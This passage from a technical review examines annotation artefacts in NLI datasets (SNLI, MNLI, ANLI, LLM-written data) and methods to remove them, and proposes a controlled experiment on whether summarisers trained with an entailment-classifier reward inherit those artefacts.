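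On MNLI, where the patterns are weaker, the best result on hard pairs after deletion was 66.4%, against 65.6% with all the data.

### Weighting pairs and hiding the label

Another option is to keep every pair but count some more than others. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used a hypothesis-only classifier to estimate the probability $P(y \mid h)$ of each pair's label $y$ given its hypothesis $h$. They then gave the pair the weight

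$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y \mid h) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that limits the largest weights. If a hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction and $P(y \mid h)$ is 0.95, the pair's weight is about 1. If a hypothesis with "nobody" is an entailment and the probability is only 0.02, the weight is 50 when $\epsilon$ is 0 and 8.5 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The rare counterexamples therefore make up for the common cases.

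The table shows the percentage accuracy of DIIN, a classifier that takes both the premise and the hypothesis as input. SICK and JOCI are useful tests because nobody wrote their hypotheses to fit a label.

| Trained on | Weights | Own test set | Hard pairs | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 87.0 | 73.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| SNLI | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 83.6 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| MNLI | None | 76.2 | 66.2 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
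| MNLI | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 71.5 | 66.1 | 58.4 | 48.8 |

Accuracy fell on the datasets' own test sets, where the artefacts help, and rose on SICK and JOCI. The largest gain was on JOCI after training on MNLI. MNLI's artefacts are misleading there, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI did slightly worse than chance on JOCI. Like the sentences in SICK and JOCI, generated summaries are not written to fit an NLI label.

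It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing artefacts. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the weights removed only part of SNLI's signal, and a hypothesis-only classifier's ROC AUC fell from 85 to 77. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the AUC fell to 53, close to chance, but the gains on SICK and JOCI shrank to 0.6 points each. With no limit on the weights, the AUC fell to 48, so the weighting had slightly reversed some of the regularities, much as deletion would do with "no". For MNLI, though, most of the gain on JOCI remained when the weights removed nearly all of the signal.

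Adversarial debiasing leaves the data alone and changes the training. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and a second classifier, called the discriminator, tries to predict the label from the hypothesis's numbers alone. The training objective is

$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \log p_D(y \mid E(h)) - \log p_C(y \mid E(h), E(x))\big]$$

where $x$ is the premise, $E$ the encoders, $D$ the discriminator, $C$ the NLI classifier and $\gamma$ the strength of the debiasing. The discriminator learns to guess the label, while the encoders learn to make that guess harder and still give the NLI classifier what it needs.

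Liu and colleagues applied this to InferSent. The basic version hardly helped on SNLI's hard pairs, so they emphasised pairs with giveaway patterns when training the discriminator and pairs without them when training the NLI classifier. They also adjusted this emphasis during training.

| Training of InferSent | SNLI all | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI all | MNLI easy | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
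| Ordinary | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 | 70.4 | 92.7 | 54.4 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 91.1 | 54.7 |
| Adversarial, with adjusted emphasis | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 79.4 | 58.8 |

The last version did much better on hard pairs but lost about 4 points overall on each dataset. Easy pairs are valid inferences too, so a developer who used this classifier as a reward would get less reliable scores for ordinary text. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) tested a similar discriminator and a method that perturbs training examples, and concluded only that they "may help" models show less of this bias.

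Deleting patterns, weighting pairs and adding a discriminator all target the wording of the hypothesis, so they do not directly address the lexical overlap heuristic.

### Adding counterexamples for word overlap

To supply some of the counterexamples that MNLI lacks, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the 30 HANS templates to its training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT trained on the enlarged set got nearly every HANS pair right, and its accuracy on MNLI was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before.

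BERT could have done this by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time withholding six templates and then testing the classifier on them. The table gives some of BERT's results.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | MNLI only | Other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
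| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | Not entailed | 22% | 98% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | Not entailed | 0% | 17% |
| The president remembered that the actors performed | The actors performed | Entailed | 99% | 43% |
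| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

The first three rows are encouraging, especially for summaries that drop "said that" or "probably", but the last two show new errors. McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives from the added data, which still contained passives whose hypothesis reversed who did what. They suggest that BERT learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

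BERT also began to reject "The banker ran" when the premise started "Because the banker ran". Its accuracy on such pairs fell from nearly 100% to 3%. A reward with that flaw would penalise a summariser for reporting that a library's roof is unsafe if the article says the library closed "because the roof is unsafe". SNLI's artefacts could also make a classifier undervalue supported reasons, so in this case the repair might cause the same error it was meant to prevent.

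The benefit extended beyond HANS. On another set of pairs, which swap the two sides of a comparison, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### What adversarial collection left in ANLI

The people who wrote ANLI's hypotheses had a reason to avoid cues the models had already learned, and the hypothesis-only signal did weaken from round to round. Nie and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to how people phrase hypotheses, for example by using more negation in contradictions.

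RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 43.3% and 43.0% on ANLI's second and third rounds with both premise and hypothesis, only 0.7 and 1.5 points more than with the hypothesis alone. The model that saw both texts still scored 86.3% on MNLI without training on it, so the small gain doesn't mean that ANLI teaches a classifier to ignore the premise. The gain may be small because the test sets contain only pairs that had fooled similar models.

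Individual writers may have left traces in the data too. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set and called the difference in accuracy on their pairs negligible. But after training on ANLI, SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on these writers' pairs. After training on only SNLI and MNLI, it scored 31.1% and 31.4%. A gap that appears only after training on ANLI would be expected if the classifier had learned some writers' habits, though the reserved writers' pairs could differ in other ways.

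Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's other training data also made little difference on the tests most closely related to artefacts. Accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.7% on SNLI's hard pairs, from 61.9% to 62.2% on a negation test, and from 67.9% to 67.4% on a word-overlap test. On a test of numerical reasoning, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. ANLI made the classifier better at some kinds of reasoning, but there is no evidence in these results that it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation or word overlap.

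Barrantes and Herudek tested whether ANLI makes a classifier better at choosing summaries. They trained three pretrained models on MNLI and then on ANLI, and tested each before and after the ANLI training on the 373 sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues. BERT's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 75.3%, RoBERTa's from 78.6% to 82.6%, and XLNet's from 79.4% to 81.0%. These gains amount to 15, 15 and 6 more correct choices.

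Barrantes and Herudek expected ANLI to help because it discourages shortcuts, but it also added about 163,000 training pairs, many with longer premises. A fair comparison would have added the same number of pairs collected in the ordinary way. RoBERTa still made some bad errors after training on ANLI. In one source sentence, Saleh talked about a masked militant who appears in beheading videos. RoBERTa scored a summary that said Saleh appears in the videos much higher than one that correctly said he talked about the militant.

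### Data that language models write or label

Proebsting and Poliak (2024) described their experiment with hypotheses written by language models in an earlier paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They compared two hypothesis-only classifiers, BERT and the much simpler Naive Bayes, which considers single words. They also checked 300 labels from each dataset by hand.

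| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct | Naive Bayes accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 64 | 72 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 85 | 91 |
| Mistral | 83.7 | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses were the easiest to classify without the premise, so checking the labels would not have revealed this problem. In GPT-4's data, 97% of the hypotheses containing "outdoors" are entailments and 94% of those containing "friends" are neutral. Some of the patterns in GPT-4's hypotheses also appear in those written by crowd workers. BERT trained only on GPT-4's hypotheses correctly predicted 65% of SNLI's labels.

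Synthetic data can be built to avoid this flaw. Part of MiniCheck's recipe pairs the same claim with a document that supports it and with a version of that document that lacks a necessary sentence. Because the claim is identical in both pairs, a hypothesis-only classifier should learn little from them. The altered documents could still contain cues that give away the label.

TrueTeacher (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order of writing and labelling. Summarisation models first write summaries of news articles, and a large language model then labels each one as consistent with its article or not. Since no summary is written to fit a label, the usual cause of annotation artefacts is absent. But the labels could still contain systematic errors, as in Pang and colleagues' first Sudoku experiment. If the labelling model consistently accepts one kind of unsupported summary, the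 classifier will learn to accept it too.

The newer data did not clearly improve the classifier in a comparison reported in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). The paper's system selects short passages from its sources and then writes sentences based on them. Human raters judged whether the passages supported each sentence. Kendall's rank correlation with their judgements was 0.466 for the older TRUE classifier and 0.455 for TrueTeacher.

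The published confidence intervals are about 0.01 wide, which is implausibly narrow for samples of 150 texts. They probably describe the average over 1,000 resamples, so the two classifiers are best treated as tied.

Slobodkin and colleagues also found that averages of the classifiers' yes-or-no outputs matched the raters much better than averages of their probabilities did. Averaging probabilities lowered TRUE's correlation with the raters to 0.348. Developers who train on the probability may therefore be using the less reliable form of the score.

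### A controlled test of inheritance

None of these studies trained a generator on the scores of both an original and a cleaned classifier. A limited search found no other experiment that trained the same generator against two classifiers differing only in their artefacts, though recent work may include one. Roit and colleagues hope that better NLI models will make their method more effective, but they used only one classifier as the reward.

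Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, compared two classifiers before training a summariser with an entailment reward. Both were trained on MNLI, where RoBERTa's accuracy was 90.2% and BART's was 89.9%. On Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, RoBERTa chose correctly 89.8% of the time and BART 71.9%. Classifiers trained on the same data can evidently differ greatly in how accurately they assess summaries. Generators trained with different classifiers could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

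The two classifiers in a controlled test should therefore start from the same pretrained model and be trained on equally many pairs, with the same mix of labels and genres. One would be trained on MNLI as collected, and the other on a version in which cues such as "never" and "because" are equally common under every label. Researchers should train several copies of each with different random seeds, then choose copies that are equally accurate on human-labelled summaries. They should also put the scores on the same scale, because a more confident classifier would have a stronger effect on the generator.

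Researchers could start with Liu and colleagues' training sets. ESIM scored 74.9% after they deleted MNLI patterns above 70%, and 74.6% with a random sample of the same size. But the two versions differed by only 1.4 points on hard pairs, which might be too little to show up in a generator's text. Researchers could therefore add a third classifier whose training data exaggerate the artefacts. If artefacts affect the generator, its text should change progressively from the balanced classifier to the original to the third.

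The experiment would train the same generator several times with each classifier, keeping the source articles, KL penalty and number of training steps fixed. Roit and colleagues' smallest summariser collapsed into very short output, so a generator with at least 770 million parameters would be safer.

While the generator trains, a separate hypothesis-only classifier, trained on the original MNLI hypotheses, would score the summaries without their articles. Its scores would not be used in the reward. Suppose its average probability of entailment starts at 0.40, and rises to 0.55 when the balanced classifier provides the reward and to 0.70 when the original does. The rise to 0.55 could occur because short, general claims are more likely to be entailed. The extra 0.15 would be evidence that the generator had learned the artefacts from the original classifier.

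Interpreting that difference requires human labels, because a summariser that writes "because" less often may only have stopped inventing reasons. Raters who don't know which classifier supplied the reward would mark the reasons and negations that the source supports. If summarisers inherit the classifier's artefacts, the one trained with the original classifier should lose more of these supported reasons and negations.

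Testing the lexical overlap heuristic would require a separate pair of classifiers, one trained on MNLI plus HANS-like pairs and the other on MNLI plus the same number of ordinary pairs. Summarisers trained on each one's scores could then be compared on how much they copy and how often they drop a necessary "said that" or "unless".

Researchers could start with reranking, which takes little compute. Each classifier would choose from the same candidate summaries, and researchers would count the supported negations and reasons in the summaries it chose. A difference between the classifiers would show that the artefacts affect selection. Even without a difference, a generator could still inherit the artefacts, because training can amplify a preference too slight to change the choice among a few candidates.
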